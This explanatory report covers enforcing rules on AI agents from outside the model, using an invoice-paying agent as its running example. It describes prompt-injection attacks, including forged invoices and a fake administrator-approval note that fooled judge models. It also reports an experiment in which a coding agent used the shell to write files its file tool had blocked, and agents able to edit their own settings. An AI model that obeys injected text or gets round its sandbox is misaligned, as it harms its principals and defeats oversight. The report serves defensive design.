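# Enforcing rules on AI agents through hardware and software: what is technically feasible

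## What does it mean to enforce a rule on an AI agent from outside the model?

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code, sending email or making payments. A model on its own only produces text. Once someone connects it to files, passwords and a bank account, its text can trigger actions, and the agent's owner will want some assurance that the agent follows certain rules.

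Enforcing a rule from outside the model means arranging an AI agent's surroundings so that a forbidden action fails even if the model attempts it, just as a bank refuses a transfer above an account's limit however honest the customer is. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and models have become much better at it, but training doesn't guarantee that they always will. Many of the ideas behind outside enforcement come from research on shared computers in the 1970s. Interest in applying them to agents grew in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that had gone beyond their intended boundaries, according to NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, an August 2026 article by the chipmaker's safety and security teams.

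### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from a folder, answers suppliers' emails and sends payment orders to the bank. The company wants six rules to hold:

1. The agent reads only the invoice folder and contacts only the bank and mail servers.
2. It pays at most €20,000 a day, and paying more than €5,000 a day to one supplier needs a person's approval.
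3. Only the approved version of the agent, acting for the finance department, may pay.
4. Suppliers' bank details never reach outsiders.
5. Every supplier query eventually gets a reply.
6. The agent does not pay an invoice that it has reason to believe is false.

A computer can easily compare a day's payments with €20,000, but it is much less clear how it could check what an agent has reason to believe.

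### The layers of an agent

Engineers often describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the program, such as Claude Code or Codex, that runs the model in a loop, decides what text it sees, offers it tools and keeps track of the session. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the popularity of this description to early 2026, and people still use the terms loosely. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions for a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what the model sees; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

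The harness itself runs on top of other things, and a rule can sit in any of them.

| Layer | What it does | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including requests to act | Reads an invoice and proposes a payment |
| Harness | Turns the model into an agent by managing its loop, context, tools and sessions | Passes the model's request to a payment tool |
| Runtime | Surrounds the agent and its tools as they execute, and can grant or refuse them access | Exposes one folder and holds the bank password |
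| Operating system | Manages the machine's files, programs and memory | Opens the invoice file, starts the payment tool |
| Network | Carries traffic to other machines | Carries payment orders to the bank |
| Hardware | Executes all of the above, and can keep some keys and memory out of software's reach | The server's processor and network card |

When an agent pays a €3,200 invoice, the harness first gives the model the invoice text, its instructions and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool, the account number and the amount. The harness reads the request and starts the tool inside the runtime. The runtime supplies the bank password, the operating system opens a connection, the network carries the order, and the bank applies its own checks. Each of these handovers can be an enforcement point, where something compares the action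 with a policy (a rule precise enough for a machine to apply) and allows or blocks it.

Real products do not separate these layers so neatly. NVIDIA's list adds software that coordinates several harnesses, and the article notes that one product may fill several roles. The harness has also taken over work that lower layers used to do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, point out that a coding agent now manages files, starts processes and loads extensions much as an operating system does. They looked for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in widely used agents, mostly through documentation and source code. Only 11 had a faithful counterpart, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. As a result, whatever the model outputs runs by default with the full authority of the person who started the agent. The title compares this to ring 0, a processor's most privileged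 mode.

### Influencing an agent and limiting it

To apply the €20,000 limit in rule 2, the company could write it into the agent's prompt or choose a model whose developer has trained it to be careful with money. Either step makes an overpayment less likely. The company could also put the limit in a payment gateway, a separate server that adds up the day's payments and blocks any that would take the total past €20,000. If the gateway is the only route to the bank, it blocks the overpayment even if the model fails to recall the limit, misreads it or chooses to ignore it.

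NVIDIA distinguishes behavioural controls (training, prompts and harness logic), which influence what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls (the runtime and the layers beneath it), which determine what the agent can do. It argues that both are necessary, but that only infrastructure should ultimately determine which actions are allowed. NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because it develops such a runtime, OpenShell.

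The article probably overstates its case when it says that every control in the harness depends on how the model will behave. A line of code that rejects large payments does not depend on the model, even if it sits in the harness. Macedo makes such a control part of the definition, and Li and colleagues count hooks, which are scripts that intercept tool calls, among the defences outside the model. NVIDIA's better argument is that developers design harnesses to be easy to modify, with plugins and replaceable parts, and a layer built that way cannot reliably protect its own checks. A limit in the harness therefore works as long as the agent cannot edit the harness or reach the bank some other way, which is hard to ensure if the agent can write files and run commands.

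Many harnesses also ask the user for permission before risky actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes these permissions from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The sandbox sets the boundary, permissions determine what the agent may do inside it without asking, and either can fail while the other still works.

NVIDIA acknowledges that infrastructure controls can enforce a policy that is wrong. If someone enters €200,000 into the gateway by mistake, the gateway will enforce that figure. The controls also cannot guarantee what happens beyond the enforcement point, since a bank can accept an order and then fail to complete it. But given the same approved policy and verified facts, they reach the same decision every time, and the agent cannot opt out.

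### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the main reason to doubt that influence works perfectly, and this doubt strengthens the case for limits. An agent's instructions and the material it reads both reach the model as text. An attacker can therefore put text in a web page, an email or an invoice that may redirect the agent as if it came from the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. For example, an attacker might write in a forged invoice that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has already approved the new account.

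Crude versions of this attack, which simply order the model to ignore its instructions, are becoming less effective. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the effective ones now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. In a 2025 example, outside researchers wrote a plausible office email about restructuring materials that included a request to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it.

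Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the success rate of skilled attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, show that without safeguards the success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. By August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), injections hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of OpenAI's tests. The figure for the newer model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, works out to 0.21%. These tests differ in their attacks and settings, so they do not form a single trend line, but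 the overall improvement is clear.

A rate of 0.21% would still mean about two successes in a thousand attempts, and an attacker can easily send thousands of emails. The figure also comes from OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model, so attackers who use different methods may do better. Training on more known attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported a case in which it left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. *HarnessRisk* (2026) put 14 combinations of model and harness through 128 test cases, and every combination had safety failures. Attacks succeeded less often when the model explicitly recognised the risk, but models that recognised a risk often still failed to refuse or to contain the damage.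 Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals have begun to develop injection tools aimed at agents.

OpenAI advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the company's systems cap the refunds. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action worth hijacking. The invoice agent's job is to read suppliers' documents, so the company can't remove the first and has to limit the second. The limits it chose in rule 2 would let an attacker who fully controlled the agent take at most €5,000 a day through one fake supplier, or €20,000 a day through four, without anyone's approval.

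### The reference monitor

The standard answer to what would make the gateway trustworthy dates from a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) treats the threat as a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run any program. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop such a user. An agent with a valid password and injected text in its context poses much the same threat.

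The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each resource. In the invoice agent's row, the entry under the invoice folder would be "read", and the entry under the personnel files would be blank. Anderson set three requirements:

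- *Nobody can tamper with it.* If the program under control can alter the monitor, the monitor's decisions are worthless.
- *It always runs.* If some programs escape the check, then those programs are themselves part of the security system, and must meet the same requirements.
- *It is small enough to analyse and test completely.* Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, a program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had repeatedly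 broken into it.

Li and colleagues apply the same three requirements to modern defences for agents. Rules in the system prompt fail all three because the model may not follow them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with them. Checks outside the model do better. Li and colleagues rate hooks as tamper-proof and impossible to bypass but only partly verifiable, and sandboxes on the host machine as meeting all three requirements.

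Those ratings apply only to the paths that a check covers, as the same authors showed in experiments on three coding agents. In a mode that skips approval prompts, the file tool of Google's Gemini CLI still blocked writes outside the agent's working folder, but the shell, a tool that runs any command, had no such restriction. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the shell to write the file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the attempt. Nobody had attacked the agent, which was only trying to finish its task. In the same mode, all three agents could also write to their own settings files. This raises doubts about whether they meet the requirement about tampering, although the experiment did not show that the altered settings took effect.

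*AgentKernel* (2026) describes the difference as one between a library, which a program can choose to call, and the core of an operating system, which every program has to go through. NVIDIA concludes that, in practice, the boundary must be in place before the agent starts and must enclose the harness, its plugins and its tools.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that if a monitor intercepts every effect and correctly identifies each one, the actions it allows will satisfy the policy whatever the agent proposes. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. However, the monitor checks effects and cannot check the intentions behind them. Payments of €3,200 on a real invoice and on a forged one can look identical at the gateway. *Kairos* (2026) argues that whether an action is authorised often depends on where the underlying information came from and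 what the principal wanted. It adds that a monitor can only approximate the information's origin, and that the principal's wishes cannot be spelled out for it in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse must therefore either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

### Least privilege

A reference monitor enforces whatever list it receives, so somebody has to decide what goes on the list. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

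The invoice rules also apply two other principles from the same paper. Access should depend on permission rather than exclusion, so rule 1 lists the two servers the agent may contact instead of the ones it may not. Where feasible, a mechanism should also need two separately held keys, and the approval required above €5,000 is in effect the second key.

Agents often run with far more privilege than they need, because the easiest way to set one up is to give it the user's own account. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes code, which should not have permission to release it to customers. NVIDIA recommends credentials that cover one task and expire soon, and prefers to keep the password out of the agent's reach. In the invoice agent, the runtime would attach the bank password to approved orders, so the agent could not reveal the password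 even if it followed an injected instruction to do so. Limiting privileges is harder when nobody knows in advance what the job requires. A request like "Help me with my work" is broader than paying invoices, and may require nearly all of the user's privileges.

### Four tasks and four grades

Anderson's monitor assumes that the system has reliably identified every user, and it leaves physical and communications security to other measures. For agents, the work divides into four tasks. Identity means establishing which agent is acting and for whom. Enforcement means checking each action against a policy and blocking any that it forbids. Intent detection means inferring what an agent is trying to do from its actions, its written reasoning or the activity inside the model. Supervision means people watch the agent, approve its riskier actions, and can stop it or reverse what it has done.

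Rule 3 depends mainly on identity. Rules 1 and 4 and the daily limit in rule 2 need enforcement, while the approval in rule 2 requires supervision. Rule 6 seems to need intent detection, or at least some way to see what the agent has concluded about an invoice. Rule 5 is unusual because no single action breaks it.

The mechanisms for these tasks differ a great deal in maturity, and four readiness grades mark the difference:

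- **In wide use:** many organisations rely on the mechanism in production, and engineers know its common failures.
- **Available but little tested:** a company can buy or download it today, but there is little independent evidence of how it holds up against capable agents or attackers.
- **Prototype:** researchers have built it and measured it, usually on a small scale, and no dependable product exists.
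- **No known method:** nobody has shown how to do it reliably, even in a laboratory.

Each grade applies to a mechanism in a particular use. Daily spending limits on bank accounts are widely used, for example, but that alone does not show how ready a gateway is to identify which of several agents spent the money. The grades also measure how mature a mechanism is, not how strong it is. Companies commonly put rules in prompts, but those rules meet none of Anderson's requirements.

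## Which kinds of rule can a machine enforce at all?

Even a perfect gateway could not enforce all six of the company's rules. A gateway can only block or allow actions, and some rules have a form that blocking cannot enforce. Others contain words that no program can apply exactly. Most of the theory behind these limits predates language models, and several researchers extended it to agents in 2026.

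### Rules that a monitor can enforce by blocking

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program's steps as it runs and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a mechanism has information about the program's past steps and its next one, but not about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

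Because of this, a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy allows or forbids each run of the program without reference to other runs. A violation must also show up after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo it. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. Let S be the set of allowed runs. S is a safety property if, for every run σ outside S, there is a number i such that every run that begins with the first i steps of σ is also outside S.

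The €20,000 daily limit is a safety property. If the agent orders payments of €12,000, €6,000 and €3,200 on the same day, the third would take the total to €21,200. Once that payment is made, nothing the agent does later can change the fact that it exceeded the limit, so the monitor has to refuse the third order.

Schneider describes monitors of this kind as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of the moves it can make between them as events arrive. If an event arrives and the list contains no move for it, the monitor steps in. For the daily limit, the state is simply s, the number of euros paid so far today, which starts at zero:

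| Event | Condition | New value of s |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a payment of a euros | s + a ≤ 20,000 | s + a |
| Midnight passes | None | 0 |
| Anything else | None | s |

No row covers a payment that would take the total above 20,000, so the monitor blocks it. If the total is counted in cents, this automaton has 2,000,001 states, but the gateway only needs to store the current total.

Schneider's monitors halt the whole program, which would be a drastic response to one oversized invoice. A gateway can instead refuse the order, tell the agent and let it continue. Schneider found that giving monitors this option does not change which policies they can enforce. Several monitors can also run together and enforce all of their policies, so the operating system could enforce rule 1 while the payment gateway enforces rule 2.

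*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a similar result for gates that approve or block an agent's tool calls. A gate can stop every violation without blocking any permitted action only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute whether each new action would break it. Daily caps per recipient meet these conditions if the gate has a trustworthy clock and keeps a separate total for each recipient. That covers the €5,000 threshold for a single supplier.

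Ray also found a reason to keep policy languages simple. If rules can only use totals that never go down, such as the amount spent so far under a spending cap, and cannot compare one total with another, a program can check in advance whether a set of rules will ever block anything. If the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up and can test them for zero, no program can check this in every case. A company that writes its rules in such a language may not find out that one of them has no effect.

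### Rules that something must eventually happen

Halting an agent never breaks a safety property, because an agent that is switched off can't read forbidden files, overspend or leak information. However, it also can't do the work it is supposed to do, such as answering suppliers' emails.

Rule 5, that every supplier query eventually gets a reply, is a liveness property. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) formally defines this as a property that a run can always go on to satisfy, however it has begun. A query that has waited three weeks might still get a reply tomorrow. The monitor can therefore never establish that the agent has broken the rule, and halting the agent would only ensure that the reply never comes.

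The company could add a deadline, such as two days. A violation would then be visible at a definite moment, which would make the new rule a safety property. But a monitor could not enforce it by halting the agent because, as Schneider points out, stopping a program does not stop time from passing. The monitor could only notice the missed deadline and alert someone.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change what the agent does. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress an agent's actions or insert their own. The paper requires these monitors to be sound, meaning that the resulting run always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the policy keeps its meaning. Under these requirements, edit automata can enforce some liveness properties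 as well as safety properties.

Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold each payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then release both. A gate that has to decide immediately can't do this, so it may allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that the agent was about to confirm. However, an agent that needs the bank's response before it can write the confirmation would wait forever while the payment is held.

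For rule 5, the ability to insert actions is more useful. The mail server could keep a list of open queries and send a stock reply to any that are still open after two days. If any reply counts, this ensures that the rule is followed as long as the mail server works. But a stock reply such as "We have received your message" doesn't explain to a supplier why an invoice is still unpaid. A monitor can insert only what someone has prepared in advance or what it can work out itself, and working out the real answer would mean doing the agent's job.

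### Rules about what outsiders can learn

Part of rule 4 is easy to enforce. A mail gateway can block any outgoing message that contains a supplier's account number, just as it can block a message to a forbidden address.

But an agent could reveal something about the account number without writing it down. Suppose it proposes a phone call on Thursday when the last digit is even and on Friday when it is odd. Nothing in an email that says "Thursday" shows whether the choice depended on the account number. To find out, one would have to repeat the run with only the account number changed and compare the two emails.

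Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for policies of this kind. An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, each represented by the set of all runs it could produce. Many secrecy policies require that secret inputs make no difference to what outsiders observe, and checking this means comparing runs. For some versions of these policies, two runs together can prove a violation that neither could prove alone.

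*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. A single run can't violate a policy that only forbids differences between runs. So a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of such a policy, however intelligent the monitor is.

Pandey and colleagues illustrated the result with an assistant that schedules meetings. It offers one time slot if a calendar entry is an ordinary meeting and a different slot if it is a confidential interview. Nine language models judged the assistant's actions one at a time. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials, and the other objected in three. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and the other did in 17 of 30 trials. The experiment shows that such a leak would be hard to catch, but not that it is common. When they tested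 Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant in 80 trials, it did not leak.

A monitor that can't enforce secrecy exactly can still enforce a stricter rule that implies it. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send any message after it has read a file. The automaton needs only two states, "has read a file" and "has not", and no message can carry anything the program learned from a file. For the invoice agent, this policy would enforce rule 4 but break rule 5. Invoices contain bank details, so the agent could never answer another supplier after opening its first invoice.

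Data tracking, which labels sensitive information and follows it through the system, blocks fewer harmless messages. But simple tracking would miss the choice between Thursday and Friday, because the email contains no labelled data. Tracking that also covers choices influenced by the secret would catch it, but Pandey and colleagues note that it would also reject nearly everything the agent discloses after reading the secret.

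They suggest avoiding the problem by generating each message only from information that its recipient is allowed to learn. The company could have a second agent answer suppliers' emails without ever receiving the bank details. That agent could not leak them, but it also could not tell a supplier which account the company has on file.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Agents also write programs. The invoice agent might write a script to process a month's invoices, and the company might want to check the script before running it. Rice's theorem (1953) limits such checks. For any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

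*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches through the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe amounts to proving the conjecture. A checker that could certify every safe program would have to settle countless other problems of the same sort.

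Some recent papers conclude from Rice's theorem that controlling an agent's behaviour is hopeless in general. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) argues, for example, that no analysis can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether an agent will stay within a refund limit. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) goes further and applies the theorem to monitors, arguing that no monitor can determine in general whether a program's next action will violate a policy, unless one restricts the programs.

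The argument about refunds is correct for analysis in advance, but extending it to monitors is misleading. The program has to submit each action to the gateway for approval, so the gateway does not need to predict it. If Pérez-Acle's program ever found its number and tried to pay out €200,000, the gateway would compare the amount with the limit and refuse the payment, which requires no analysis of prime numbers.

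*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that no check of a program's text can decide in every case whether the program will perform a harmful action. It also proves that a monitor can prevent every harmful action, without stopping any harmless program, if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop each one.

The difficulty returns when the harm comes from what the agent delivers. If the agent emails someone a script, sending the email is an ordinary action, but the script may do damage when the recipient runs it. The monitor would have to judge in advance whether the script is harmful, which Rice's theorem proves is impossible in general. A second monitor on the recipient's machine could still block the harmful actions when the script attempts them.

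Time limits make it possible to check what a program will do, but not always quickly. If a script may run for at most an hour, a checker can always find out what it does in that hour by running it in a sandbox. But Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take roughly as long as running them. For any faster checker, someone can construct a program that it gets wrong. Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody is trying to produce them. In a sample of 2.2 million short random programs, a test that ran each one for 128 steps missed none of the unsafe ones. Because attackers do try to produce them, a checker meant to stop every unsafe program has to reject whatever it can't prove safe. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they may run inside an operating system's core, does this, so it rejects some harmless programs.

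### Rules that require judgement

Rule 6 forbids the agent from paying an invoice that it has reason to believe is false. In form, this is a safety property like the spending limit. A gateway could enforce it with a single comparison if every invoice were reliably labelled "true" or "false", but nobody can supply those labels.

Lawyers have long seen the same problem with turning laws into code. Laws use many words, such as "reasonable", whose application depends on the case. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites several legal scholars who doubted that programmers could reduce such language to fixed rules. Leenes and Lucivero, for example, wrote in 2014 that code is inflexible, whereas law is open to interpretation and often calls for creative reasoning.

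The company could replace "false" with conditions that a program can test. For instance, the gateway might pay only if the invoice matches a purchase order and the supplier's bank account has not changed in the past 30 days. These conditions are easy to enforce, but they differ from the original rule. A fraudster who has seen a real purchase order might satisfy both, and an honest supplier who has just changed banks will fail the second.

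O'Keefe and colleagues reply that translation into code is no longer necessary. Language models can already read laws and reason about them "with some reliability", and can use search tools to find statutes and case law. They expect future agents to keep track of changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They therefore propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that refuse to break it, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Models have improved a great deal since the article appeared, which strengthens the case that they can interpret vague rules.

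The proposal mainly concerns how the agent behaves, so on its own it influences the agent without limiting it. But the company could put the same ability outside the agent by having a separate model examine each invoice before the gateway releases the money. This would probably catch many forgeries that the fixed conditions miss.

The company would lose the guarantee. A gateway that compares a total with €20,000 is right every time, provided the total is correct. A model that judges invoices will sometimes pass a false one and sometimes block a genuine one, and making it stricter means it passes fewer false invoices but blocks more genuine ones. Ray shows that every judge has this kind of trade-off, and that combining several judges cannot do better than the best possible use of the information they share.

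Small error rates also compound over repeated attempts. If a judge misses a fraction β of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of H attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a miss rate of 1% and 100 forged invoices, that chance is about 63%.

Calibrating a judge on past cases can keep its average risk below a chosen level, but sometimes only by blocking everything. The assurance applies only to cases that resemble the past ones, and an attacker will look for cases that don't. When Ray added a short note to the judges' input claiming an administrator's approval, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven models tested.

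Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules of this kind as tolerated error rates and specifying the expected use and attacker. Rule 6 might then require that the system pay no more than one in 200 forged invoices of the types found in last year's audit. This is less satisfying than "never", but the company could test whether the system complies.

Models can also help without acting as the judge. Exact policies are laborious to write. The one used to test *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. To find mistakes in a policy, *Tether* uses a language model, which tries either to prove that the rules prevent a given kind of harm or to find a sequence of allowed actions that causes it. The model can make mistakes, but the proof checker Lean verifies every proof and rejects faulty ones, so the finished policy keeps its guarantee.

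### The six rules classified

| Rule | Kind | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only the invoice folder and contact only two servers | Safety | Enforce it exactly |
| 2. Keep to the spending limit and get approval for large payments | Safety | Enforce it exactly by keeping running totals |
| 3. Only the approved agent may pay, and only for the finance department | Safety | Enforce it exactly if it can verify who is acting |
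| 4. Keep bank details from outsiders | Hyperproperty | Enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless messages |
| 5. Eventually reply to every supplier query | Liveness | Send a stock reply or report a missed deadline |
| 6. Do not pay invoices that seem false | Safety, but with a term that needs judgement | Enforce a substitute exactly, or the rule itself with errors |

Rule 3 has the simplest logic of the six, since the gateway only has to compare each order's sender with a short list. But an order arrives as a message over a network, so the gateway needs a way to tell which agent sent it and on whose behalf.

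## How can a service know which agent is acting, and for whom?

To apply rule 3, the payment gateway must confirm that an order comes from the approved version of the agent and that the agent is acting for the finance department. Companies already have good methods for doing this with ordinary programs, and these also work for a single agent inside one company. They work much less well when agents pass tasks to other agents or deal with other organisations. No credential (a secret or signed token that proves identity or grants access) can show whether someone has redirected the agent that holds it.

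### What there is to identify

"Which agent is this?" can mean several things:

| Question | Answer for the invoice agent | What can carry the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The name and version of the language model | A hash of the model's weights |
| Which software version? | The harness, prompt and tools that the company approved | A hash of the software package |
| Which running instance? | The copy that started on one server at 9:00 | A short-lived certificate |
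| Which principal? | The finance department, through a named officer | An access token |
| With what authority? | To pay approved invoices | The permissions in that token |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, that confusing these levels leads to solutions that do not fit the problem. For example, the model's name would be of little use to the gateway, because the same model may pay invoices for one customer and write poetry for another. Rule 3 depends on the software version and the principal. The gateway has to learn both through a running instance, because the instance sends the order.

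Engineers have not always kept these levels apart. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. At its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, a joint session discussed identifiers that do not clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). The distinction matters once an agent starts sub-agents, because a service may then receive requests from many copies of the same software, each with a different task.

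Agents have no equivalent of the fingerprint or face that a bank can use to recognise a returning customer. Anyone with an agent's files can copy it exactly, it may respond differently to the same input, and many agents keep no memory between sessions. A service therefore has to rely on the machines and organisations that vouch for the agent.

### Borrowed passwords

Running an agent under a user's own account gives it too much privilege and hides who acted. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. If the invoice agent logs in as the finance officer, the bank's records attribute every payment to the officer. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026), a security company's blog post, gives the example of an agent that follows an injected instruction to export a customer list at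 two in the morning, which the log shows as an ordinary export by an ordinary employee.

Many companies instead give agents an API key, a long-lived password for programs. It works for anyone who obtains it, and NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If five agents share a key, the service can't tell which of them made a payment, so the company can't set a separate limit for each.

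Otsuka and colleagues report a survey by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents. Only 21.9% of organisations in the survey treated agents as having their own identities, and another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. Respondents put their confidence in their ability to govern agents at 82%, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed. Gravitee benefits if the problem looks large, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages. NIST, which sells no such product, describes the same practices based on public comments and discussions with industry, but gives no figures for how common they are.

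### From login to payment

Suppose the finance officer starts the invoice agent, and the company wants to avoid a shared password. The agent first needs its own identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used standard, gives each running program a name made of the company's domain and a path such as "finance/invoice-agent".

Software called SPIRE issues the credentials, and part of it runs on every server. When the agent asks for its credential, SPIRE checks details of the requesting program, such as the user account it runs under, the hash of its software package and the cloud machine it is on. If these match what the company has registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential in the agent's name. Another program on the same server can't get the agent's credential just by asking.

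The hash lets the company admit only the approved version, as rule 3 requires. But it covers only what is in the package, so it may not cover the model, which often runs on its developer's servers, or the prompt, which may change while the agent works. The check also relies on the operating system's report of what is running, and hardware attestation can make that report more reliable.

Next, the credential has to show whom the agent is acting for. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets people give an application access to their calendar, for example, without handing over their password. OpenID Connect builds on it to confirm who has logged in. In an extension of OAuth called token exchange, published in 2020, the agent sends its own credential and the officer's token to the company's authorisation server. The server returns a new token that names both:

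| Field | Content in the example | What the gateway learns |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The finance officer | Whom the agent acts for |
| `act` | The invoice agent | Which agent is acting |
| `aud` | The payment gateway | Where the token is valid |
| `scope` | Pay approved invoices | What the agent may do |
| `exp` | 10:15 | When the token stops working |
| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | Who may use the token |

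According to Darinor, an October 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, the body behind OpenID Connect, recommended this kind of delegation instead of letting agents impersonate their users. South, Marro and colleagues had made a related proposal in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), with one token for the user, one for the agent and a third that links the two and states what the agent may do.

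The last field in the table protects against the use of stolen tokens. Anyone who copies an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. With the DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) extension, the agent also signs every request with a private key that never leaves its machine, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the signatures needed to use it.

When a payment order arrives, the gateway checks that:

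1. the company's authorisation server signed the token;
2. the token has not expired and is meant for this gateway;
3. the signature on the request matches the agent's key;
4. the agent is on the approved list and the officer belongs to the finance department;
5. the token permits this kind of payment.

Then the gateway applies the limits in rule 2.

The token expires at 10:15, and the agent then has to request another. If the company discovers at 10:05 that something is wrong, it can tell the authorisation server to refuse that request, but the existing token would still work for ten minutes. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP) closes this gap by notifying services immediately when they should stop accepting a token, but the gateway has to subscribe to these notices. Stopping an agent in an emergency also involves more than its tokens.

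A separate store can hold the agent's tokens, just as the runtime can hold the bank password. Otsuka and colleagues call this store a token vault. The agent presents a reference number, and the vault either makes the call itself or issues a token for that call alone.

SPIFFE and OAuth are widely used for ordinary software. Combining them for agents is possible today but little tested, although the survey reports that the payments company Block already does so in production. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents without a new protocol. The draft comes from people at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. It has since been adopted by WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group that develops ways for programs to prove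 their identity across different systems. According to the survey, the draft's security section was still a placeholder in April.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

The invoice agent may start a sub-agent to deal with one supplier's backlog. The chain then runs from the finance officer to the agent to the sub-agent. The sub-agent shouldn't be able to do anything that the agent couldn't, and the same limit applies at each further step down the chain. Engineers call this scope attenuation.

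In the example, the agent may pay any approved supplier. It requests a second token for its sub-agent from the authorisation server, limited to one supplier, €4,000 and the next 30 minutes. The server refuses any request that exceeds the agent's own authority. If the sub-agent then tries to pay a forged invoice from someone else, the gateway rejects the payment.

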